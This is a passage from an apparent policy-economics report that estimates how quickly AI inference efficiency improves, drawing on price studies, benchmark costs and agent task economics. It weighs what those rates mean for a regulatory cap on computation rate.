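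An index that follows individual models after their release fell by only 7% per year over the same period. The progress came in steps, from new models that offered more capability at similar prices. Half of the total decline came in February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered the data, and September 2025, when GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano did. From January to July 2026 the index didn't fall at all.

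| Study | What it prices | Which models it follows | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (2025) | One token | Cheapest above a threshold | 9 to 900 times |
| Erol and colleagues | One correct solution | Cheapest option | 3.23 and 24.5 times |
| Roodman | One test question at a given score | Cheapest option | 13 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | One run of a test | Best combinations of price and score | about 5 to 12 times |
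| Zhu | One token | All listed models with scores | 1.7 times |

### Why the estimates differ so much

The highest figures come from very short periods. The 900-fold decline is for matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, and is based on four models released between May and December 2024. The fitted price fell 53-fold over those seven months. Extending that pace to a full year gives about 870-fold, but nobody observed such a fall. A single cheap model at the end of a short series can greatly raise the yearly rate.

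Estimates also depend on whether a study follows the cheapest model or the whole market. Market-wide indexes fall more slowly because many available models are poor value. According to Zhu, an OECD index fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or 2.4-fold per year, which is close to the top of Zhu's range. But this can't fully explain the differences between studies. Zhu also found that the price of the cheapest model above the median capability of January 2025 fell 1.6-fold per year, and the price of the cheapest above the 75th percentile fell 2.3-fold. Both rates are far below those from studies of earlier years.

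Tokens per task account for another part of the gap. Reasoning models often write far more than older models, so their price per token can fall while the cost of a finished answer rises. Gundlach and colleagues cite this as one reason their estimates are lower than those of Cottier and colleagues. Conversely, if newer models reach an old score with shorter answers, the price per token doesn't reflect that saving. Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task but had token counts only from the summer of 2026 and applied them to all earlier months. The resulting estimates range from a substantial fall to a substantial rise. Zhu has also withdrawn an earlier result on this question, so the index can't show whether finished tasks became cheaper.

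Test scores can exaggerate progress, because a small model will look more capable than it is if its training data contain the questions of a public test. Zhu examined the ten tests that anchor the capability scale and found six that behaved differently for models from different years. Contamination is a plausible cause, though not the only possible one. Leaving out these six tests hardly changed the ranking of models but changed the distances between them. In the version of the index that takes the capability estimates at face value, the yearly fall shrank from 2.4-fold to 1.5-fold. Studies that rely on one test at a time are open to the same problem and can't reduce it by averaging across tests.

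The measured rate of decline also depends on the period covered. Cheap open models and a price war arrived in the first two years after GPT-4's release, and the slowdown that Epoch AI reports would make any later sample show a slower decline. Zhu's period begins in 2025 and ends with seven months of no decline. But it contains only 18 monthly changes, so one important release could alter the result. Starting the index a month later lowers the rate from 0.51 to 0.43 log points.

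### Separating algorithms, hardware and competition

The price of a task can be split into the parts that matter for a cap. With f for operations per token, n for tokens per completed task and u for utilization, as before:

price per task = (f × n / u) × (hardware cost per operation at rated speed) × (price / cost)

Calculating g for an installed-capacity cap from a price trend requires dividing out the falls in hardware costs and in the ratio of price to cost. For a performed-operations cap, any growth in utilization must also be divided out.

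Gundlach and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, come closest to doing this. They collected old copies of Artificial Analysis' price pages from the Internet Archive, covering April 2024 to November 2025, and took the lowest price offered for each model. They then multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model used on three tests, which Epoch AI had recorded. This gives the cost of running each whole test, so the measure reflects the length of a model's answers as well as its price per token.

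The tests are GPQA Diamond, a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix faults in real software. GPQA Diamond has the most data, with 138 prices for 93 models. SWE-bench Verified has only 21 prices for 19 models. For each test they fitted:

log(cost of the test) = β0 + β1 × log-odds of the score + β2 × time

Log-odds means ln(score / (1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where further changes are harder to achieve. The coefficient β2 measures how cost changes over time at a fixed score. The main results use only models on the Pareto frontier, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. The table gives the yearly fall in cost as a factor.

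| Test | Models | Data points | Yearly fall | 90% interval | After hardware adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Frontier, all | 53 | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Frontier, open | 35 | 4.6 | 2.2 to 9.6 | 3.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | All open models | 72 | 1.2 | 0.6 to 2.4 | 0.85 |
| Mock AIME | Frontier, all | 42 | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 | 8.2 |
| Mock AIME | Frontier, open | 30 | 4.7 | 1.9 to 11.3 | 3.3 |
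| Mock AIME | All open models | 55 | 2.7 | 1.4 to 5.2 | 1.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Frontier, all | 13 | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32.2 | 3.3 |

Open models are useful here because anyone with suitable chips can run them and sell access. Competing hosts can't charge much more than the computation costs, so a falling price should mostly reflect better technology. Gundlach and colleagues therefore start from the open models on the frontier and then remove the fall in hardware prices, which they put at 30% per year. For GPQA Diamond:

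algorithms = 4.60 × 0.7 = 3.22

competition = 5.32 / 4.60 = 1.16

The hardware factor is 1 / 0.7 = 1.43, and the three factors multiply to the original 5.3-fold fall. By this account, most of the fall came from needing less computation. On the mock AIME, the same steps give factors of 3.28 for algorithms but 2.5 for competition.

The hardware step contains a small error. The 30% figure comes from an Epoch AI analysis and is the yearly improvement in performance per dollar, so the price of an operation falls to 1 / 1.3 of its earlier level, a drop of 23%, not 30%. Dividing by 1.3 gives 3.54 for GPQA Diamond and 3.60 for the mock AIME. The correction is small compared with the statistical uncertainty, since the 90% interval for the original GPQA figure of 3.22 runs from 1.5 to 6.8.

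The competition factor is less reliable because it compares two trends with heavily overlapping intervals, and the sample of all models also contains the open ones. Closed models could have become cheaper faster because their developers had better methods, in which case algorithms account for part of the factor of 2.5 on the mock AIME. The opposite error is also possible, since hosts of open models may have started with high margins and lost them as more hosts entered the market. The calculation would count the resulting price drop as technical progress.

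Across all open models, without the frontier requirement, the cost of a given GPQA score fell only 1.2-fold per year. After the hardware adjustment the factor is 0.85, which means that the computation used for a given score rose by about 18% per year, though the interval of 0.43 to 1.70 is compatible with no change or a moderate fall. Open models as a group apparently didn't become more efficient at this test. Developers build models for many purposes, and a new model that is fast, or good at a language other than English, may be poor value for answering science questions.

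The frontier is the better guide for a rate cap, because an operator at the legal limit has a strong reason to choose the most efficient model available. But the frontier on a single test favours models that happen to do well on that test, perhaps because their developers optimised for it, so an operator who needs one model for many kinds of work would probably gain less than 3-fold per year.

### Faster at the top, slower at the bottom

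The yearly fall in cost also depends on how demanding the fixed capability is. Gundlach and colleagues sorted models into bands by their GPQA Diamond score and fitted a trend to the cheapest models in each band. The cost fell 31-fold per year in the highest band but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. The bands rank in the same order for open models. They suggest the reason may be that developers apply distillation and mixture-of-experts designs more to highly capable models.

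Age could explain much of it as well. A model that sets a record is usually large and wasteful, because its developer cared more about the score than the cost. Once others know the score is possible, they find cheaper ways to reach it, and the easiest savings come first. High scores are also recent, so the top band contains mostly these early savings. The slowdown from 66% to 32% per quarter fits this explanation. The figures from Erol and colleagues don't fit it well, since the cost of a correct solution fell much faster on MATH 500 than on the harder AIME.

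If the pattern holds, a cap loosens fastest for the newest capabilities, which are likely to worry regulators most. A cap might prevent all but a few operators from using a new ability when a developer first demonstrates it, then lose much of that effect within a year. The cap loosens slowly for skills that small models acquired long ago, but it hardly restricts those skills.

### What a fixed budget buys

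Gundlach and colleagues also measured how much scores improve when the cost of running the test stays the same. This is closer to the position of an operator under a cap, who can't add computation to get a better result. On GPQA Diamond, models below a given cost stopped improving much, while the best score at any price kept rising. On the mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified, models with small budgets improved about as fast as the rest.

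In the regressions, the log-odds of a correct GPQA answer rose by 1.30 per year among frontier models, but by only 0.68 with the cost held constant. The table shows how far each rate would raise a model from 50% accuracy in one year.

| Test | Score after a year, cost free to rise | Score after a year, cost fixed |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 79% | 66% |
| Mock AIME | 93% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75% | 71% |

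About half of the progress on GPQA Diamond, measured in log-odds, thus came with higher spending. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that mathematics and programming benefited more from reinforcement learning, which improves a model without directly making it more expensive to run. The GPQA result seems to conflict with Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, which found that scores on this test rose by about 2 points per month at a fixed model size. Both can be true if small models improved partly by writing longer answers. In that case f stayed the same while n grew, and an operator at the cap would have gained less than one would expect from the model's size.

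Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose 3-fold to 18-fold per year. Developers spent the savings, and more, on better results. A cap would eventually stop them from doing this, but only for tasks that occupy a large share of the cluster, such as a long research project with thousands of copies of a model. A test question that costs a few dollars of computation uses only a tiny part of what a cluster of 10^20 FLOP/s can do in an hour.

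### Estimates closer to operations

Measuring operations directly would avoid the need to separate margins from technology. Gundlach and colleagues compare their threefold rate with a figure from *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), which reports a 3.1-fold gain from better models with the effect of hardware removed. The two figures are similar but measure different things over different periods.

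Saad-Falcon and colleagues at Stanford and Together AI tested how well models small enough to run on a personal computer answer chat and reasoning questions. Accuracy per watt of power drawn by the chip rose 5.3-fold from their 2023 setup, Mixtral-8x7B on an NVIDIA workstation card, to their 2025 setup, GPT-OSS-120B on an Apple M4 Max. They attribute a factor of 3.1 to the models and 1.7 to the hardware.

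The text gives the period as two years, so the yearly gain from models is the square root of 3.1, or about 1.8. (One chart's caption says 16 months, which would make it 2.3.) But the 3.1 is only the gain in accuracy, because the share of questions answered successfully rose from 23.2% to 71.3%, a factor of 3.1. A regulator can't learn from this how much less computation the questions answered in 2023 require today. The 1.8 is therefore not an estimate of g, and the study can't confirm the threefold rate.

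Token counts are a closer measure of computing use. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) reports Epoch AI's figures for FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27% at its high reasoning setting. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 got the same score at its low setting with 5 million. That is an 8.6-fold reduction in eight months, or about 25-fold at a yearly rate.

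This is a large fall in n, but f may also have risen. OpenAI doesn't publish the number of active parameters of either model, and o4-mini was the small version of its generation. If GPT-5.2 performs five times as many operations per token, the real saving is 1.7-fold, and if it performs nine times as many, there is no saving. The comparison also uses settings at which the two models happen to score equally, so it shows a possible saving rather than a typical one. There is also a limit to how short answers can get. Harder tasks often inherently require more steps, as Epoch AI argues in a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, and a model can't skip all of them.

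The remaining evidence is based on parameter counts and leaves out n. The Densing Law gives an 11-fold gain per year, while the 2.3-fold reduction from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B to Qwen3-14B, released seven months apart, comes to about 4-fold per year. Together these figures make a rate of several-fold per year plausible for f alone on some tests, but they don't support a precise number for f × n.

### A range for g

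For an installed-capacity cap, the open frontier models give the best starting point, a factor of 3.2 to 3.6 per year, depending on the test and on how one removes hardware prices. The other price studies can be adjusted in the same way. Dividing Roodman's 13-fold fall by 1.3 for hardware gives 10, and dividing again by a competition factor between 1.16 and 2.5 gives 4 to 9. The same two adjustments to the slower 4.7-fold decline that Epoch AI found after two years give 1.4 to 3.1.

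Zhu's figures for the cheapest capable models, 1.6 and 2.3, drop to between 1.2 and 1.8 after removing the effect of hardware, and allowing for shrinking margins would lower them further. But they are prices per token, so they would not include savings from shorter answers. A range of 2 to 6 with a central value of 3 seems reasonable. The value could be above 6 only if competition contributed little to the fall since 2023 and public tests measure small models accurately. It could be below 2 only if the quiet first half of 2026 was typical and answers didn't get shorter.

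A performed-operations cap loosens more slowly, because the threefold residual still contains utilization and quantization. No price series shows how much they contributed, so an example has to do. The data of Gundlach and colleagues cover 19 months. Suppose that in this time the typical host moved from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic and thereby doubled its output per chip. That is a gain of 1.55-fold per year. Suppose also that better serving software raised utilization by 20% per year, about as much as NVIDIA's smallest gain between two rounds of MLPerf, which were seven months apart. Then:

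g = 3.22 / (1.55 × 1.2) = 1.7

If hosts had made these improvements before April 2024, the whole 3.22 would remain. DeepSeek served its model in 8 bits by early 2025, but other hosts may have switched later or not at all.

| Kind of cap | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed-capacity cap, rated at 16 bits | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Performed-operations cap, all operations counted equally | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |

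These ranges are judgments based on a few noisy studies and have no statistical confidence level. If the regulator gave low-precision operations less weight, as Aguirre proposes, the gain from quantization would again count toward g, which in the example would be 3.22 / 1.2, or about 2.7. Aguirre's figure of 2.5 falls within both ranges, even though it comes from image recognition.

The gap between the two kinds of cap should narrow as utilization and quantization approach their limits. Once they reach those limits, g would be the same for both caps. The price data end too early to show whether the gap has begun to narrow.

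Both ranges apply to a capability that models have had for a year or two. For a capability that has just appeared, the 31-fold fall in the highest GPQA band becomes a factor of roughly 10 to 20 under an installed-capacity cap, after the same adjustments for hardware and competition. The 1.7-fold fall in the lowest band becomes a factor of at most 1.3. Any single value of g should therefore be quoted with the capability it refers to and the date a model first reached it.

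## Chat, narrow and long agentic tasks gain at different rates

How much a cap loosens also depends on the kind of work. Reducing the operations per token, f, cuts the computation needed for every language task, but the number of tokens per completed task, n, falls less reliably. A chat answer has a natural length, whereas an agent working on a software project for hours may read and write millions of tokens and still fail.

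### Short answers and narrow systems

For short chat answers, n changes little, so g is roughly the yearly fall in f. Small models can already do much of this work. In tests by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, models that fit on a personal computer successfully answered most chat and reasoning questions. The main exception is factual recall, which Li found hardly improves at a fixed model size.

The cap barely restricts chat anyway. If a question and its answer total 1,000 tokens, the model in the earlier example, with 100 billion active parameters, could handle 500,000 exchanges per second under a performed-operations cap, or about 43 billion a day. Chat users can also switch to smaller models when computing power is scarce, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts they will if demand from agents with long contexts drives up the price of the best models.

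Narrow systems, such as those for image recognition or protein structure, usually do a fixed amount of computation for each input. A program that labels photographs, for example, runs its network once per photograph. It has no long reasoning to shorten, so efficiency gains must come from a smaller or better-designed network. Aguirre's factor of 2.5 for image recognition may reflect such gains, though possibly only in training.

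Specialising can save far more computation than a year of general progress. The ARC-AGI tests are coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. ARC Prize, the foundation that maintains the tests, also runs a contest for purpose-built programs, with a computing budget of $50 for 120 puzzles according to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry solved 24% of the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.20 each. A year before that contest, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) predicted that o3 might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even with a setting that costs thousands of dollars per puzzle. The comparison is loose, because one figure is a forecast and the contest used its own set of puzzles. But the contest program's low cost didn't depend on loosening a cap. The program can't do anything else, and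 general models have since passed its score.

### The price of an ARC puzzle

The cost of a fixed capability, solving puzzles from the original ARC-AGI-1 test, appears to have fallen steeply, though little of that fall may be certain. The usual comparison starts with a preview of o3 that cost about $3,000 per puzzle in December 2024. A little over a year later, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 98% of the puzzles at $0.52 each, according to an ARC Prize post that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. On these figures, the price fell almost 5,800-fold.

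The $3,000 estimate is out of date. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task* reports that ARC Prize raised it tenfold in 2025. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) remarked that many people had assured him the price would soon fall, but it rose instead. ARC Prize now gives $4,560. The amount of computation in the original test never changed, but the version of o3 that OpenAI eventually released was not the one tested, so ARC Prize had to base its estimates on another product's price. It used o1-pro's price in March 2025 and switched to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens in December 2025.

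Token counts are a better basis for judging a rate cap. The table's Gemini figure is an upper bound because it assumes the whole $0.52 paid for output. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* lists Gemini 3 Pro at $12 per million output tokens, and *Gemini Takes the Lead* says version 3.1 kept that price.

| System | Score | Tokens per puzzle | Price per puzzle |
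|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | 57 million | $4,560 |
| o3 preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | 335,000 | $26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | up to 43,000 | $0.52 |

The price fell about 8,800-fold from the first row to the last, as the number of tokens fell at least 1,300-fold and the price per token fell 6.7-fold. The reduction in tokens would loosen either kind of cap. It is unknown how much of the drop in price per token would do the same, because neither company publishes its model's active parameters.

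The 1,300-fold reduction also starts from a very wasteful method, in which OpenAI had o3 attempt each puzzle 1,024 times. This took 170 times as many tokens as six attempts and raised the score by only 12 points. Compared with the six-attempt run, tokens fell about 8-fold and the price about 50-fold, while the score rose by 22 points. The saving at an unchanged score of 75.7% would be larger, but these figures don't show by how much. Developers also had another year to prepare for a familiar type of puzzle. OpenAI had already trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize hadn't tested a version without that training.

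The price of top scores seems to have stopped falling since then. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 solved 97.5% of the puzzles at "slightly higher cost" than previous leaders (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). Its two reasoning settings got the same score, so extra thinking no longer helped on this test.

The token counts also cast doubt on Aguirre's estimate that o3 used 10^21 to 10^22 operations per puzzle. If o3 had 100 billion active parameters, its 57 million tokens per puzzle would take about 1.1 × 10^19 operations, before counting attention. It would need almost 9 trillion active parameters to reach the low end of Aguirre's estimate. At 1.1 × 10^19 operations per puzzle, matching a person who takes 10 to 100 seconds per puzzle would require between 0.1% and 1% of the cap, rather than all of it. Under a cap on operations performed, a model of the same size that used 43,000 tokens per puzzle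 could solve over 11,000 puzzles per second, compared with about 9 for o3.

### Why failures matter more on long tasks

An agent can make a mistake at any step, so long tasks fail more often. The post *Agent economics* builds an informal cost model on Ord's idea that an agent's chance of success has a half-life. If the half-life is two hours, the agent completes half of all tasks that take a person two hours and a quarter of those that take four. Suppose each attempt costs an amount proportional to the task's length T, and the agent starts again after every failure. With a half-life h:

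cost per success = cost of one hour's work × T × 2^(T/h)

The table shows the cost in units of one hour's work without failures, and what happens if a better model has twice the half-life.

| Task length | Half-life 2 hours | Half-life 4 hours | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2× |
| 2 hours | 4 | 2.8 | 1.4× |
| 8 hours | 128 | 32 | 4× |
| 16 hours | 4,096 | 256 | 16× |

Greater reliability therefore loosens a cap much more for long tasks than for short ones. Reducing the operations per token helps less. With a half-life of two hours, cutting them to a third would lengthen the task an agent can finish with the same computation from 8 hours to only about 10.4.

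These figures probably exaggerate the effect. An agent that saves its work doesn't have to start over, and a more reliable model may write more tokens per attempt. The post's model has since been revised in response to a comment from Ord. But even a weaker effect would give long tasks a different g from chat.

### The dispute over reasoning and agents

Ord argues that recent progress has a recurring cost because reinforcement learning helps mostly by enabling models to make good use of longer outputs. Developers pay for training once, but longer outputs add to the cost of every run. On one of OpenAI's charts for its o1 model, 100 times as much inference raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord concludes that matching the gain from inference would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement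 learning.

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) extends the argument to agents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half its attempts. Ord divides the cost of a task by its length to get an hourly cost. He reads from a METR chart that GPT-5 costs about $13 per hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 per hour, about as much as a human software engineer, on two-hour tasks. The longer task costs $240 and the shorter one about $10, so a task 2.7 times as long costs about 25 times as much. If half the attempts at the longer task fail and the operator can recognise the failures, each success costs $480. Grok 4's hourly cost rises from $0.40 at its cheapest point to $13 where its performance levels off.

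Ord calls this moderate evidence. The chart covers few models, and the prices for OpenAI's models may be several times too high because METR had to estimate them. He also couldn't use METR's total spending, since METR keeps spending until an agent stops improving, and sometimes far beyond that point.

Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the burden is real but temporary. All the models in Ord's analysis were state of the art when they came out, so his comparison doesn't show how quickly the cost of matching them falls. Developers can distill large models into smaller ones, and they can teach models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Epoch AI estimates that overall cost falls very roughly 5-fold to 10-fold per year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI system first manages it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI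 also considers the evidence on reinforcement learning thin, because OpenAI's chart has no numbers on its computing axis and better training methods could change the slope.

The reply relies partly on the fall in tokens on FrontierMath. But the cost fell only about threefold over the same eight months, because the newer model cost more per token. FrontierMath also tests mathematics rather than long tasks that use software tools. Epoch AI acknowledges that agents may need models of some minimum size, however well developers distill them. It adds that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and tend to do especially well on benchmarks, so part of the measured fall may not carry over to real work.

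Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* disagrees with Ord on another point. Longer tasks also cost more when humans do them. If an agent's cost rises in proportion to the human cost, the agent is doing more work at the same efficiency. Progress would be unsustainable only if the agent's cost rose as a share of the human cost. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was sustainable, with exceptions such as the methods behind gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its charts use invented data, so they don't test this. Ord asks METR to plot hourly cost against release date for many models, which would be a better test.

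Ord and Epoch AI could both be right, since Ord is mostly concerned with what a new ability costs when it appears and Epoch AI with how that cost changes afterwards. If so, a rate cap could delay a new use of agents. Suppose a task needs 100 times as much computation as an operator can spare. If that requirement falls tenfold per year, the cap delays the task by two years. The delay is 2.9 years if the requirement falls fivefold per year, and 4.2 years if it falls threefold. Epoch AI's rates describe prices, which also fall when hardware gets cheaper, so a delay under a cap would be longer than one calculated from those rates.

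### What agents used in 2026

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, puts agents in unfamiliar games and scores them on how few actions they need to win. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% and cost over $10,000 to run on 55 games, or more than $180 per game, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to ARC Prize. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline to carry out its solutions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Fewer actions don't necessarily mean less computation, though, because an agent can write any number of tokens before each action.

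Much depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to its task and controls what it remembers. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* gives an example with the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard harness dropped the oldest text when the model's context filled up, so the model lost what it had learned about the game. OpenAI instead let the model condense its history and keep its earlier reasoning. Condensing the history raised the score and reduced the number of output tokens. A change like this lowers n without changing the model's weights.

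Notes from a stronger model may have a similar effect. In Agno's *ARC-AGI Arcade*, a small Gemini model scored 37 on its own and wrote 195,000 tokens per game. With notes from a larger model, it scored 96 and wrote 65,000. Agno sells software for agents and ran the test itself, so the result needs independent confirmation. The total must also include the larger model's computation, which adds little per run only if many later runs reuse the notes.

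A model's efficiency on other tests does not reliably predict how well it will do agentic tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro led Artificial Analysis' general index and cost $892 to run on the whole set of tests, compared with $2,486 for Claude Opus 4.6. On GDPval-AA, which tests longer professional tasks, it scored 40%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 57%, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*. An operator might therefore need a more expensive model for agents than for questions and puzzles.

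Agents may also run out of memory before arithmetic capacity, because each one needs its own KV cache. A report listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions with efficient open models. Under an installed-capacity cap, operators could run more agents by adding memory to the same arithmetic hardware.

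### One adjustment for unequal gains

Suppose the half-life of agents doubles in a year, from two hours to four, while operations per token halve and the length of an attempt stays the same. Under the half-life model, g is then 2.4 for a one-hour task, 8 for an eight-hour task and 32 for a sixteen-hour task. If a regulator cut the cap to a third that year, operators could complete 20% fewer one-hour tasks but 2.7 times as many eight-hour tasks and nearly 11 times as many sixteen-hour tasks. For familiar chat abilities with a g of 1.3, the work possible under the cap would fall by more than half. The score bands of Gundlach and colleagues show a similar spread within a single test.

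A regulator could instead set the yearly reduction by the progress of long agentic tasks, since these come closest to the runaway research that Aguirre wants to prevent. Chat would have a large margin at first, but repeated reductions would eventually use it up. A more immediate problem is that long tasks are expensive to test. ARC Prize's leaderboard leaves out systems that cost $10,000 or more to run. When ARC Prize changed its instructions to the models, it did not retest six earlier ones because that would have cost an estimated $40,000. After Opus 4.8's run, it also announced a spending limit for each game. These limits are reasonable for a foundation with a small budget, but they cut off the most expensive runs, which a regulator would most need to see. To calculate g for agents, a regulator would need to fund long tests and require developers to disclose active parameters, token counts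 and failed attempts.

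## Whether efficiency would keep rising under a cap

The estimates of g come from years when developers' computing power grew quickly. A cap would end that growth for the largest operators. Researchers need computation to test new methods, so progress might slow. But an operator who can't add chips has a stronger reason to save operations.

### How much computation an innovation takes

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (July 2025), Peter Barnett of MIRI catalogued 36 pre-training innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. Pre-training is the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations in the original publication's experiments and estimated the speed of the hardware they ran on.

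| Innovation | Purpose | Total FLOP | Hardware, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | splits text into tokens | 9.0 × 10^18 | 2.3 × 10^13 |
| Transformer | the network design behind current language models | 4.0 × 10^19 | 8.5 × 10^13 |
| RMSNorm | keeps a network's numbers in a stable range | 1.4 × 10^20 | 1.5 × 10^14 |
| FlashAttention | computes attention with less memory traffic | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.5 × 10^15 |
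| ZeRO | spreads training across many chips | negligible | 5.0 × 10^16 |

Nine of the 36 methods took almost no operations to develop. Most such methods compute the same result as before, only faster, so their inventors just had to time them on enough hardware.

Barnett then counted how many innovations would have been possible under various caps. About half could have been made with only the computation that trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or with only eight H100 chips. He thinks even this overstates the effect of a cap, because researchers could have run their hardware for longer or designed cheaper experiments. However, the count weights every innovation equally. It also leaves out failed experiments, later tests at large scale and anything that closed developers keep secret.

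The operations used per innovation grew 2.5-fold per year, and the speed of the hardware grew 2.1-fold. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP, on hardware rated at 10^18 FLOP/s. Aguirre's limits on total operations and on speed are 1,000 and 100 times higher, respectively, and the median would reach neither before about 2034. His caps would therefore hardly restrict this kind of experiment for years.

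The study covers only pre-training, so it provides little evidence about inference methods. Some of the innovations it covers help with both. FlashAttention, for instance, also speeds up a finished model, though this loosens only an installed-capacity cap. The study doesn't cover speculative decoding or serving software, which probably take less computation to develop than a new network design because researchers can test them on existing models.

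### Gains that appear only at large scale

The innovations that survive a strict cap may not be the ones that matter most. Researchers measure the value of a training method by its compute-equivalent gain:

gain = FLOP needed with the old method / FLOP needed with the new method, for the same performance

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) distinguish methods whose gain is about the same at every scale from methods whose gain grows with computation. They trained small language models of two sizes. The first group of methods gave a combined gain of up to 3.5. The second group made the smaller models worse than the baseline and only matched it as the models grew. They place the transformer, mixture-of-experts and sparse attention in the second group. Mixture-of-experts and sparse attention are among the main ways to lower f.

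Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to reach a modest target for prediction error, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Their fitted curves imply a factor of 352 at 2023 training budgets. Multiplying this by the gains from a better balance between model size and data (3.7) and from all other improvements they counted (2.6) gives a total gain of about 3,360 from 2012 to 2023, or 2.1-fold per year. With a training budget of only 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might have been 20, or about 1.3-fold per year. The factor of 352 is a very long extrapolation, because their largest model had 29 million parameters.

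In *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the research organisation Forethought works from an earlier version of the same paper. It calculates that training efficiency doubled about every 7 months (3.3-fold a year) as budgets grew, but would have doubled only about every 13 months (1.9-fold a year) with budgets held at 10^18 FLOP. Nearly all of the slower gain still comes from the transformer. Forethought concludes that a hard limit on training would hold up better than the usual estimates suggest. It is much less sure about reinforcement learning and other methods applied after pre-training, for which nobody has comparable measurements.

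*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that the pattern may also have arisen because developers' budgets were growing, which led them to find methods suited to large scale. Under a lasting cap, they might instead look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

All of these figures describe training, and an inference cap doesn't stop training runs from growing. Aguirre's separate training limit is about ten times the size that Forethought gives for current runs. Until developers reach it, they can keep making gains that depend on scale, including those from sparser mixture-of-experts models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) gives a reason to expect further gains after that. It finds the largest effects of technical progress below the frontier, and g concerns the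 computation that operators need to reproduce existing capabilities. At the frontier, it attributes most progress to a nearly 5,000-fold growth in computation, compared with a 7.5-fold gain from algorithms that all developers share. The computation that different developers need for the same capability also varies by a factor of up to 61, so weaker developers could gain a lot by catching up, even without new discoveries.

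### Export controls as a partial test of scarcity

American export controls, which keep the most powerful AI chips out of China, give some idea of how developers respond to a shortage. Sanderson and colleagues compare DeepSeek-V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train on H800s, while Llama took 30.8 million on the more capable H100s. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money.

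Most of this elevenfold gap probably comes from the number of parameters each model uses per token. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters and DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion, also a ratio of eleven. If both models trained on similar amounts of text, this difference explains nearly all of the gap, and it reduces computation as much at inference as in training. But mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of their parameters for each token, are older than the export controls, and some observers doubt DeepSeek's figures. The case shows that a developer short of chips can still become more efficient, but not whether DeepSeek would have made the same choices with all the chips it wanted.

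The controls also restrict hardware, so their incentives resemble those of an installed-capacity cap. DeepSeek's memory-saving form of attention fits that pattern.

A cap would add less pressure to improve efficiency than one might expect, because every operator already saves money by using less computation. The extra incentive applies mainly to the few operators at the limit, who can't buy more computation at any price. The evidence suggests that g would stay well above 1 under Aguirre's cap but might fall once training runs reached their own limit.

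### AI systems that do efficiency research

That expectation assumes that humans do most of the research. If AI systems did it, an operator could use its permitted computation to find better algorithms, which would let the same computation do more research.

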